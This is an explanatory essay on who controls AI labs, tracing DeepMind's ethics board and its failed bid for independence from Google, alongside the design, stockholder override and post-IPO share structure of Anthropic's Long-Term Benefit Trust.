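# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and DeepMind's failed bid for independence from Google

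## Who controls an AI lab, and what did DeepMind secure when it sold itself to Google?

The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic, two artificial-intelligence companies, tried to prevent their funders from having sole control over decisions about very powerful AI. DeepMind, a London lab, sold itself to Google in 2014, partly in return for the promise of an ethics board to oversee its most advanced technology. It then negotiated for years for a legal structure partly independent of Google, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Anthropic, a San Francisco lab that has not been sold, added a special class of stock to its charter in 2023. That stock lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect most of the company's directors.

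Comparing Anthropic and DeepMind raises the question of how much leverage a lab has over its backers, meaning the owner or outside investors who fund it. DeepMind's backer is its owner, Google, and Anthropic's backers are outside investors, including Amazon and Google. A lab has leverage when it can get a backer to accept terms the backer would rather refuse, because the backer would lose more than the lab if they made no deal.

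### How control of a company works

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can replace them. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. A wholly owned subsidiary has only one stockholder, so that owner can replace the whole board at will, and through the board the chief executive.

Founders who want some check on an owner can ask for an advisory body, a contractual promise or a voting right, which differ in how well they can restrain the owner. Suppose the owner wants to license the lab's best system to an army. An advisory body can question the managers and object, but the owner can sign the license anyway. A contract forbidding military use gives the objection some force, provided that somebody other than the owner holds the contract, finds out about the breach and is willing to sue. The parties can also agree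 to cancel the contract. The holder of a voting right can elect directors who will turn the license down, or remove the ones who approved it, usually without going to court. However, whoever can amend the company's charter may be able to take the voting right away.

DeepMind got something close to an advisory body when it sold itself to Google and, by one account, a contract to back it. Anthropic's trust has votes through what the company calls Class T stock.

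### The two labs

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis was about machine superintelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and city government. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine that could do anything the brain can do. An interviewer at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described the plan to Hassabis as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. Few investors cared about AI at the time. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel and his firm made the first large investment, £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people. Elon Musk invested later, after Hassabis remarked over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket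 company, that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed the colonists there.

Anthropic grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led the work on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, thought a 2019 deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report, citing five people familiar with the episode, that Amodei and some colleagues asked OpenAI's board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and left when the board declined. In 2021, about fifteen engineers and scientists, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later the company accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, which also owns DeepMind.

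Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Stockholders still elect those directors, and the public has no right to sue them for getting the balance wrong.

### The sale of 2014

Hassabis had always told DeepMind's employees that the company would stay independent, and he thought independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Then researchers became expensive. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students put themselves up for auction to technology companies. DeepMind joined the bidding but quickly dropped out, and Google won all three for $44 million.

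DeepMind was also running short of money. By late 2012 Thiel had decided that the company was too expensive and the field too mainstream, and he would invest no further, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of Hassabis and DeepMind. Hassabis disliked fund-raising and wanted computing power, which Google could credibly promise in large amounts.

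Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, and late in 2013 Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to block Google's purchase. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, writes in Time that the two spent an hour in an upstairs closet during a Los Angeles party, talking to Hassabis over Skype. Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry," meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. It is hard to tell how serious a rival Musk was. The LessWrong reviewer describes a bid that DeepMind rejected, but tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's book, says that no term sheet (a written outline of a deal's main terms) ever reached DeepMind's board. That summary also places OpenAI's founding fourteen months after the sale, when the gap was nearly two years, so details that appear only there deserve some caution.

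Google announced the purchase in January 2014 without giving a price, and the published figures vary. LittleSis, a database of business and political connections, lists the price as more than $400 million. Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson's biography, gave $500 million. Metz and colleagues reported $650 million, which most later accounts repeat.

Why Facebook lost matters more here than what Google paid. In the New York Times account, Mark Zuckerberg offered DeepMind's founders more money but would not accept their conditions, while Google would. If so, the founders gave up money for safeguards that Google conceded to win the deal. In Mallaby's account, as both the review and the summary relay it, Zuckerberg seemed in conversation no more excited about AI than about virtual reality or 3D printing, and Hassabis concluded that Facebook did not understand what it was buying. If that was the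 deciding factor, Google might have won without conceding anything. The two accounts are compatible, and nothing published establishes which reason mattered more.

According to tianpan.co, Suleyman chose to discuss research budgets, hiring and operational independence before price. Google's negotiator, Don Harrison, proposed paying about $10 million for each of the thirty to forty core researchers, and the founders used Facebook's interest to push for more. Zuckerberg later acknowledged, apparently in good humor, that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal. The founders had leverage because Google could lose the lab to a competitor, but they lost that leverage once the sale closed.

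Metz and colleagues reported that the founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Press coverage the following year said the military ban also covered intelligence work, which would include surveillance. According to tianpan.co, DeepMind was also promised operational autonomy, staying in London and setting its own research agenda, and the ethics board had authority over AI across all of Google. That is a far larger remit than supervising one subsidiary's inventions, and the difference is an early sign of how loosely the parties had defined the board, at least in public.

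### The agreement behind the ethics board

For five years, outsiders knew only that an ethics board had been promised. In 2019, an article in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, described the contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which DeepMind and Google had signed the year before the acquisition. According to the passages quoted in 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created."

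If that is accurate, DeepMind had won much more than a right to advise, because a body with sole control of a technology can refuse to hand it over. The magazine's source also said that the arrangement was not cosmetic and gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

The evidence for this is thin, though. One unnamed person familiar with the transaction is the only source for the contract's name, effect and legal strength. Futurism also carried the story, but it was retelling the same article. The existence of a promised board is better supported, because DeepMind's founders discussed it openly and New York Times reporters described it independently four years later. The claim that the board would control the decision about AGI has no comparable support, and neither company published the agreement.

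It is also not obvious that the board was independent in the sense the founders had demanded. 9to5Google reported a rumor that its members included all three of DeepMind's founders, and Futurism described a board controlled by Hassabis and the original team. Such a board would keep Google from controlling AGI by giving that control to the founders. Google's shareholders, or members of the public with no stake in either company, might reasonably have called this a transfer of control rather than oversight.

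The board's reported power was also limited because it applied only to AGI, which did not exist. Until somebody declared that it did, Google could treat everything DeepMind made like any other subsidiary's property. It did this with DeepMind's health work. DeepMind started a division in 2016 to build software for hospitals, and two years later Google absorbed it into a new Google Health unit, with little notice to DeepMind or the hospitals. Futurism reported, again from the magazine's anonymous sources, that people at DeepMind were angry.

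### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board held its first meeting on August 14, 2015, a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson calls the body a "safety council" and Mallaby calls it the AGI safety board, but they are describing the same meeting. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended; tianpan.co also lists Suleyman. The board was heavy on executives for a panel of technologists and ethicists, and two of them, Page and Schmidt, ran Google, the company it was meant to restrain.

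Hassabis favored what AI theorists call a singleton, a joint project to build AGI safely in place of a race between rival labs. People sometimes compared the idea to the Manhattan Project. It required everyone at the SpaceX meeting to agree that the danger was serious enough to justify pooling their efforts, and Page and Musk disagreed about that. The month before the meeting, at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, Page had described a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete and the best one wins. When Musk objected that this would doom humanity, Page called him a "specieist," someone who favors humans over digital life. The two stopped speaking soon afterward, but within weeks they were both at the SpaceX meeting. According to tianpan.co, the discussion went on for hours and ended without any agreement. Musk decided that the council was, in Isaacson's paraphrase, basically bullshit.

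By the end of the year Musk was helping to launch a competitor. On November 20 Altman emailed him a plan for a new non-profit lab whose board would include the two of them and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The lab was announced in December as OpenAI, which later published the email. Altman proposed to give the safety decision to the lab's directors and write it into the bylaws, whereas DeepMind had a separate panel and a private contract with its owner.

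Hassabis took it as a betrayal. Musk and Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting, and Mallaby, quoted in the *Book review*, says they used what they heard to "double-cross him." The timing only partly supports this, because the conversation that led to OpenAI began before the meeting. Altman had already written to Musk in May 2015 about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Musk himself credits his quarrel with Page, telling a court in 2026 that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Fortune, 2026).

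Whichever came first, DeepMind could hardly go on briefing an overseer who was setting up a rival lab, and the board did not meet again in this form after its first meeting. A founder's friends and investors are the natural people to ask to join such a board, since they understand the technology and will take the founder's call. But they are also the people most likely to start or fund a competitor, and no published rule required members to stay out of the AI business.

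Something called an ethics board continued to exist. In an interview the following year, Hassabis described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. He expected to disclose their names "shortly," but the names did not follow. It is unclear whether this board was what remained of the one that met at SpaceX or a separate body. Hassabis was also trying to assemble an external board that several companies would share. Google had been more open with a council it convened in 2014 on Europe's "right to be forgotten," the rule that lets people have some search results about themselves removed. It published the members' names and let the public into the meetings.

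Secrecy mattered because outsiders could not pressure board members they could not identify, and the members could not easily appeal to the public against Google. Outsiders also did not know whether the board could see DeepMind's work on request, delay a product or decide when a system counted as AGI. But the hardest problem was enforcement, which better drafting alone would not have solved. If Google broke the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the natural plaintiff was DeepMind, which Google had owned since the sale closed and whose directors it could replace before they filed suit. The founders could resign in protest and take researchers with them, which was a real threat while they were hard to replace, but that leverage came from their value as employees, not from the contract. To get a check that did not depend on Google's goodwill, they needed a change in who held the votes, and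 in 2015 they began asking Google for one.

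## What did DeepMind ask of Google after the sale, and why did Google refuse?

In 2015 Google was splitting into a group of businesses under a new parent, Alphabet, so that ventures such as self-driving cars could run separately from search and advertising. Google's Don Harrison, who had negotiated the purchase of DeepMind, suggested that DeepMind spin out and become another Alphabet company. DeepMind gave the resulting talks the code name Project Mario. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* has the fullest account of them, and the magazine Colossus published an excerpt about them in 2026.

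Parmy Olson, who first reported the talks, later wrote *Supremacy*, a book about DeepMind and OpenAI. On the podcast Keen On America in 2024, she too said that Google had told the founders they could spin out, as Waymo (self-driving cars) and Verily (life sciences) did. But Alphabet's executives disagreed about the plan, and some, including Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, thought AI was too strategic to let go. They also argued that Waymo could expect a range of customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

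If DeepMind had become an Alphabet company, Google would no longer have managed it, but Alphabet, as its only stockholder, could still have replaced the whole board. The founders therefore also wanted an agreement on how board seats would be divided.

### How the 3-3-3 board would have voted

DeepMind proposed a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each director had one vote and a simple majority decided, a motion would have needed five votes, so DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed two votes beyond their own three.

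Suppose again that Alphabet wants to license DeepMind's best system to an army, and DeepMind's three directors oppose it. Alphabet would need two of the three independents, because with only one it would lose by five votes to four. DeepMind would also need two independents to pass anything Alphabet opposed, such as a ban on all military work. So whenever the two companies disagreed and each voted as a bloc, a majority of the independents would decide. But if DeepMind and Alphabet agreed, they would have six of the nine votes, and the independents could not stop them.

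If one independent were absent, the vote could split four to four and the motion would fail. A tie would block the army's license, but it could also block a budget that DeepMind needed.

The founders were offering to give up some power. By some accounts they dominated the earlier ethics board, but under this proposal they would have held a third of the votes and could have lost. Control of the board would have depended largely on who chose the independent directors, because a company that could pick two of them would in effect have five votes. DeepMind also needed a long-term funding commitment, because no board majority could make Alphabet keep paying. If the directors blocked a license, Alphabet could cut the lab's budget the following year.

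### The plan to walk out

The talks produced a term sheet in the summer of 2016. Term sheets are usually not binding, so Google could still back out. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive when Page moved to run Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Page could treat DeepMind as one of several Alphabet ventures, but Pichai ran the business that expected to use its research.

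The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors and leave Google. Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting, to pledge $1 billion, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which is based on Mallaby's book. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go.

Hoffman pledged money, but his pledge gave DeepMind no right to leave. Google still owned the company, and the founders would have faced serious legal obstacles to taking its work with them. The pledge also covered only a fifth of the target. DeepMind lost £477 million (around $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months, and the full $5 billion about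 seven and a half years. Even these estimates are generous, because they assume that costs would stop rising and that Google would keep buying DeepMind's work after the split.

The plan may still have been useful as a threat, because the founders and many of their researchers could resign and start again with Hoffman's money. That would have hurt Google, but the founders would have lost their computing power and years of work, so it is hard to say which side had more to lose.

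### Aviemore

In June 2017 DeepMind flew its staff to a retreat in Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands, where its leaders announced that the company would separate from Google and become what they called a global interest company. Legally, this would be a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities and other non-profits use. It would have no shares and pay no dividends.

The lack of shares mattered for control as well as profit, because Alphabet would have had no stock with which to vote out the board. But a company limited by guarantee has members instead of stockholders, and the members can normally remove directors, so the founders would still have had to keep Alphabet from dominating the membership.

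Olson told Hendrix in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024) that the planned organization was like an NGO or a United Nations body. She said DeepMind had approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected to the UN and to universities about joining the board, and that some had agreed, but she did not say which. Well-known former politicians could have put public pressure on Google if it had broken the agreement. They would have known much less about AI than the people at the SpaceX meeting, but they were less likely to start a rival lab.

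Ten days after the Aviemore announcement, Google sent back a draft of the documents marked with the changes it wanted. The founders had therefore told their staff that the company was leaving while Google was still contesting the terms. Olson said on Keen On America that the staff loved the plan. The founders may have thought the deal was closer than it was. They may also have wanted to make it harder for Google to refuse, since a refusal would now disappoint the researchers it was trying to keep.

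### The $15 billion term sheet

The two sides got closer in 2018, when they signed another term sheet under which Google would fund the new organization with $15 billion over ten years. Olson described the money as "a kind of endowment." Both Mallaby and Olson report the signature and the sum, which makes this one of the better-supported parts of the story.

An average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. If the final contract had obliged Google to pay regardless of how the board voted, DeepMind would have been safe from budget cuts for a decade. After that, it would have needed a new backer or a product to sell.

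But Google had still signed only an outline, and the deal collapsed after John Giannandrea, who led search and AI at Google, left for Apple. The most likely explanation is that Google, having just lost its most senior AI executive to a competitor, did not want to loosen its hold on DeepMind's researchers as well. DeepMind came closest to independence in 2018 and, if that explanation is right, failed partly because an executive elsewhere in the company resigned.

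The founders did not raise enough money for the plan from outside investors. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, refused to invest. Without enough money, the founders could not offer their researchers a convincing alternative to Google, and Google had less reason to fear that they would leave.

### Google's case

DeepMind was asking a lot of Google. Google would have paid $15 billion and received no shares or dividends. It would also have had to get an important technology from a company whose board could outvote it. A license to use DeepMind's research would have helped, but Google would still have had to worry about what the license covered and whether the board would extend it to the next invention. Alphabet's directors would have had to justify this to their stockholders.

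Pichai's objection also became stronger as AI improved, because Google stood to lose more by giving up control of DeepMind's research. In 2015 DeepMind was best known for software that played Atari games, and Google might have lost little by spinning it out. AI's progress also made separation more urgent for the founders, who thought that no single company should control a technology this powerful.

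Google was also afraid of losing its scientists. This fear gave the founders some leverage and probably helps explain why Google kept negotiating for so long, but it was also a reason to refuse. Researchers at an independent DeepMind would no longer be Google's employees, so Google could not simply move them to another project if it fell out with the new board. Google's best outcome was to keep the researchers hopeful about independence without granting it. Long, inconclusive talks would have helped it do that, but nothing published shows that Google negotiated in bad faith.

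Google's experience with outside overseers gave it another reason for caution. DeepMind had set up a panel of nine reviewers to examine its health division's work. They had broad access and did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the company could not control what they said about it. In the foreword to the 2018 report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, called this a "very unusual and brave arrangement for a commercial company."

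Google disbanded the panel in 2019, after absorbing DeepMind's health work. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, the reviewers had questioned their access to information, their power, and DeepMind's independence from Google. A manager at Google might see these complaints as a sign that outside reviewers are never satisfied, while a reviewer could conclude that a panel without votes lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

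In the same spring, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then canceled it little more than a week later after an outcry over some of its members. Google wrote in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council "can't function as we wanted." This must have made a board of eminent outsiders look riskier, particularly one with binding votes. But Google canceled the council over its membership, before it had advised on anything, so its failure is weak evidence of how independent directors would have behaved. The failure also came after the 2018 deal had collapsed, so it can help explain only why Google did not return to the idea.

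### The end of the talks

Mallaby writes little in the excerpt about 2019 to 2021, so it is unclear how the two sides got from a failed term sheet to a final refusal. They may have kept discussing the 3-3-3 board and the global interest company, or moved to a more modest proposal.

Page had given DeepMind a lot of freedom because he trusted Hassabis, Olson told Keen On America, and Hassabis lost that connection when Page stepped down. Page left his job running Alphabet at the end of 2019, and Pichai, who had objected to the separation three years earlier, took over Alphabet while continuing to run Google. Suleyman, one of the two founders who had recruited Hoffman, also left DeepMind's management and became a vice president at Google. During the pandemic, Olson said, Google's executives told Hassabis that DeepMind could not spin out and would be tied more closely to Google. She assumed the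 message came from Pichai but did not know.

Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal on May 21, 2021, reporting that DeepMind had told its staff in late April that the talks were over. Singh noted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) that the options DeepMind's leaders had put forward included a partial spin-out and a non-profit-style structure. A partial spin-out might have left Google with a stake, so Google seems to have rejected a milder option as well as the most radical one.

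Google said it refused because a non-profit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. The argument makes more sense if it is about what Google expected in return. Google had covered years of losses expecting to use the results, and the founders had accepted the money knowing that Google owned DeepMind. The amount spent is a weak reason by itself, because Google could not get the money back by keeping control.

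Google could also argue that its ownership had been good for DeepMind's science. Axios argues that the parent company's cash let researchers pursue long-term work without worrying much about revenue, and that this led to some of the lab's major discoveries. That is a good argument for having a rich backer, but it does not follow that the backer needed full control. The 2018 term sheet would have kept the funding without giving Google that control.

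Olson reported that an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's highest review board. Under the 3-3-3 proposal, Alphabet's people would have held a third of the seats. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) adds that, according to Google, Suleyman sat on the council. But he worked for Google by then, so his seat did not give DeepMind separate representation. Olson's story did not explain what had happened to the ethics board that Google promised in 2014.

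A DeepMind spokesperson played down the affair, telling The Verge that the company had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The wording fits Harrison's original suggestion of a separate Alphabet company, but not the plan to raise $5 billion and leave. DeepMind had just lost a long negotiation with its owner, so it could hardly have said much else in public.

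### Closer to Google

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to catch up. On April 20, 2023, Hassabis told staff that DeepMind would combine with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group (Google DeepMind, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined lab and had more influence over Google's AI than before. But the lab's main job was now to build Gemini, the AI model behind many of Google's products, so a separation became much harder to imagine.

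The military condition from the 2014 sale did not keep Gemini out of defense work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to the Fortune report *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May a group of DeepMind's London staff started a union campaign, seeking through collective bargaining some of the influence that the founders had failed to get through the board. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily.

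On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive, Fortune (2026) reported. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind, according to Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Google also moved several nontechnical teams out of DeepMind and into its corporate structure.

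People inside and outside the lab disagree about what the change means. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the lab and moving power from London to California. Google disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had been handing over duties for at least a year. But Pichai could abolish the separate chief executive's post without asking anyone at DeepMind. If a 3-3-3 board had controlled that appointment, Alphabet would have needed at least two votes from outside its own group.

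## How does Anthropic's trust get its power, and who can take it away?

Google already held all the votes when DeepMind began asking for them. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, planned for outside oversight in 2021, the year they started the company, by writing a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had law professors and corporate lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. Anthropic announced the result in 2023 as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet recommending that others copy it.

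### How the trust elects directors

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms require. Usually they hold it for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, meaning it serves a stated aim instead of named people. Its aim, like the company's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

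The trust gets its power from Class T stock, which only it holds. Anthropic created the stock by amending its charter at the close of its Series C funding round. The stock has no economic value and no vote on general stockholder matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors the trust could elect rose in steps, as the company reached funding milestones or dates, and it was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design and thought young companies ran better with fewer people to consult. The same charter amendment gave Series C and later investors a board seat of their own. The current division, in which the trust elects four of seven directors, dates from February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

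The trust has places for five trustees, who hold no equity in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so she can object before an appointment is made, but the notice requirement doesn't give her the power to block it.

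The company must also notify the trust before taking certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the charter then in force.

The trustees cannot forbid these actions themselves, so they have to rely on the directors they elect. They cannot give those directors orders, because directors owe their legal duties to the company. The trustees can therefore stop most things that a board can stop, but only if they learn of them in time and can find directors who agree.

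Four people were serving as trustees when Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, and the fifth place was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
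- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who has advised the US government on national security

Only Shah remains from the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was among those who left, and none of the four current trustees is known mainly for AI safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This may matter little when the trustees judge whether a candidate would make a good director, but it would matter more if they had to decide for themselves whether Anthropic's managers were wrong about a model's dangers.

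### Four seats, three directors

By early October 2026 the trust had filled three of its four seats on Anthropic's board. The directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the common stockholders elected, and Yasmin Razavi, who appears to have held the investors' seat.

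If the trust's directors all voted together, they would have a four-to-three majority on a full board. With one of their seats empty, the vote could tie at three to three, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie, so the managers could win. On DeepMind's proposed 3-3-3 board, a tie would have defeated the motion.

The chief executive could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, and a vote on his own dismissal would presumably count as one. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would keep his job anyway. Until the trust filled the seat, the three directors it had elected could not remove him without help from another director.

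The trustees could have solved this problem by electing somebody, but Anthropic appears to have announced no replacement for Kreps by the time its shares began trading on November 19. The listing may also have made one seat harder to fill. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that one of the trust's four seats now requires an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would be left with three directors, the same number that the other stockholders elect. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, so this detail deserves some caution until other accounts confirm it.

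### The stockholders' override

Anthropic designed the trust so that others could change it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post by lawyers who had worked on the design, describes three ways to do so. One is for the trustees and the stockholders to agree on an amendment. Another was for the trustees and the directors to agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, because the trustees might then have been able to extend their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

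The third way is for a supermajority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers described as a kind of failsafe for the stockholders. The required supermajority was to rise over time, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as the technology grew more powerful and the stakes increased.

Anthropic's announcement gave no figures. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold for changing the trust at 85% of voting power since November 2025, a year after the phase-in ended, and at 75% before then. An AI model checked these figures against a source text, so they are weaker evidence than the document itself. The checks on Longterm Wiki's page also indicate that the 75% threshold was one of two alternatives. The other relied on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, the kind that investors usually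 buy. The wording of the check on the 85% figure suggests that an alternative survived there too, so quoting 85% alone may overstate how hard the trust was to change.

The supermajority also left out some of Anthropic's largest backers. The 75% figure excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares, so an investor with only non-voting stock could not have voted to weaken the trust, however much they had invested.

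The override is probably not in the charter. Loops read the version in force in October 2026 and found no provision for other stockholders to overrule the trust. That version allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

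Some outsiders considered this override the main flaw in an otherwise good design. According to Fortune (2026), a paper judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It also divided the company's stock into five classes with very different voting rights.

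| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public stockholders and co-founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
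| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The co-founders can decide all three elections with their single Class F share, however much Class A stock other people buy. Outside investors therefore seem to have lost the seat that Anthropic created for them in 2023. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling stock to the public, Anthropic described Class N holders as primarily "strategic business partners." After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting a small dilution from extra shares. Google could replace DeepMind's whole board at any time, but its Class N stock in Anthropic gives it no vote in director elections. If Amazon or Google sells its Class N stock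 to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally becomes Class A and gains a vote.

Most of the co-founders must agree on how to use their Class F votes. If they can't, those votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favored a candidate, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the other stockholders would in effect decide the election. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

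Class T has no expiration date, so the trust would gain influence as founders left. Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A buyer who acquired most of the voting stock would then need several years to replace all the directors elected by the general vote, and would still face those elected by the trust. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If that stock passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, but those provisions would be easier to ignore without a trust that could remove directors.

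While the founders remain, they and the employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in detail. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic described in the filing as voting only on "certain limited matters," presumably including whether to overrule the trust. Employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

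The founders' Class F votes could also change who can dissolve the trust with an 85% vote. If that threshold still applied and the Class F votes counted toward it, nobody could reach it without the founders, because all the Class A stock together has only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They own some Class A stock themselves, and Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities that have given him irrevocable proxies.

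Requiring the employees' support gives the trust some protection from the founders. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its safety mission might refuse to help disable the trust. But they might also depend on the founders for their jobs and own shares that would fall in value if the trust stopped a profitable product. The founders have money at stake too. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The trustees were supposed to be the ones without a financial stake.

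### Is the trust powerless?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the conduct of AI companies, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The stockholders could apparently amend or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had published neither the size of the majority required nor the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman did not claim to know that the trust was powerless, but he argued that outsiders could not check, even though Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit.

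Anthropic met his request for disclosure by attaching the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to its filing as exhibits, so outsiders can now read the rules. Earlier in October, loops had also asked for a separate Voting Agreement. The trust appeared to be a party to it, and it might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a Voting Agreement. The public listing may have ended or replaced that contract.

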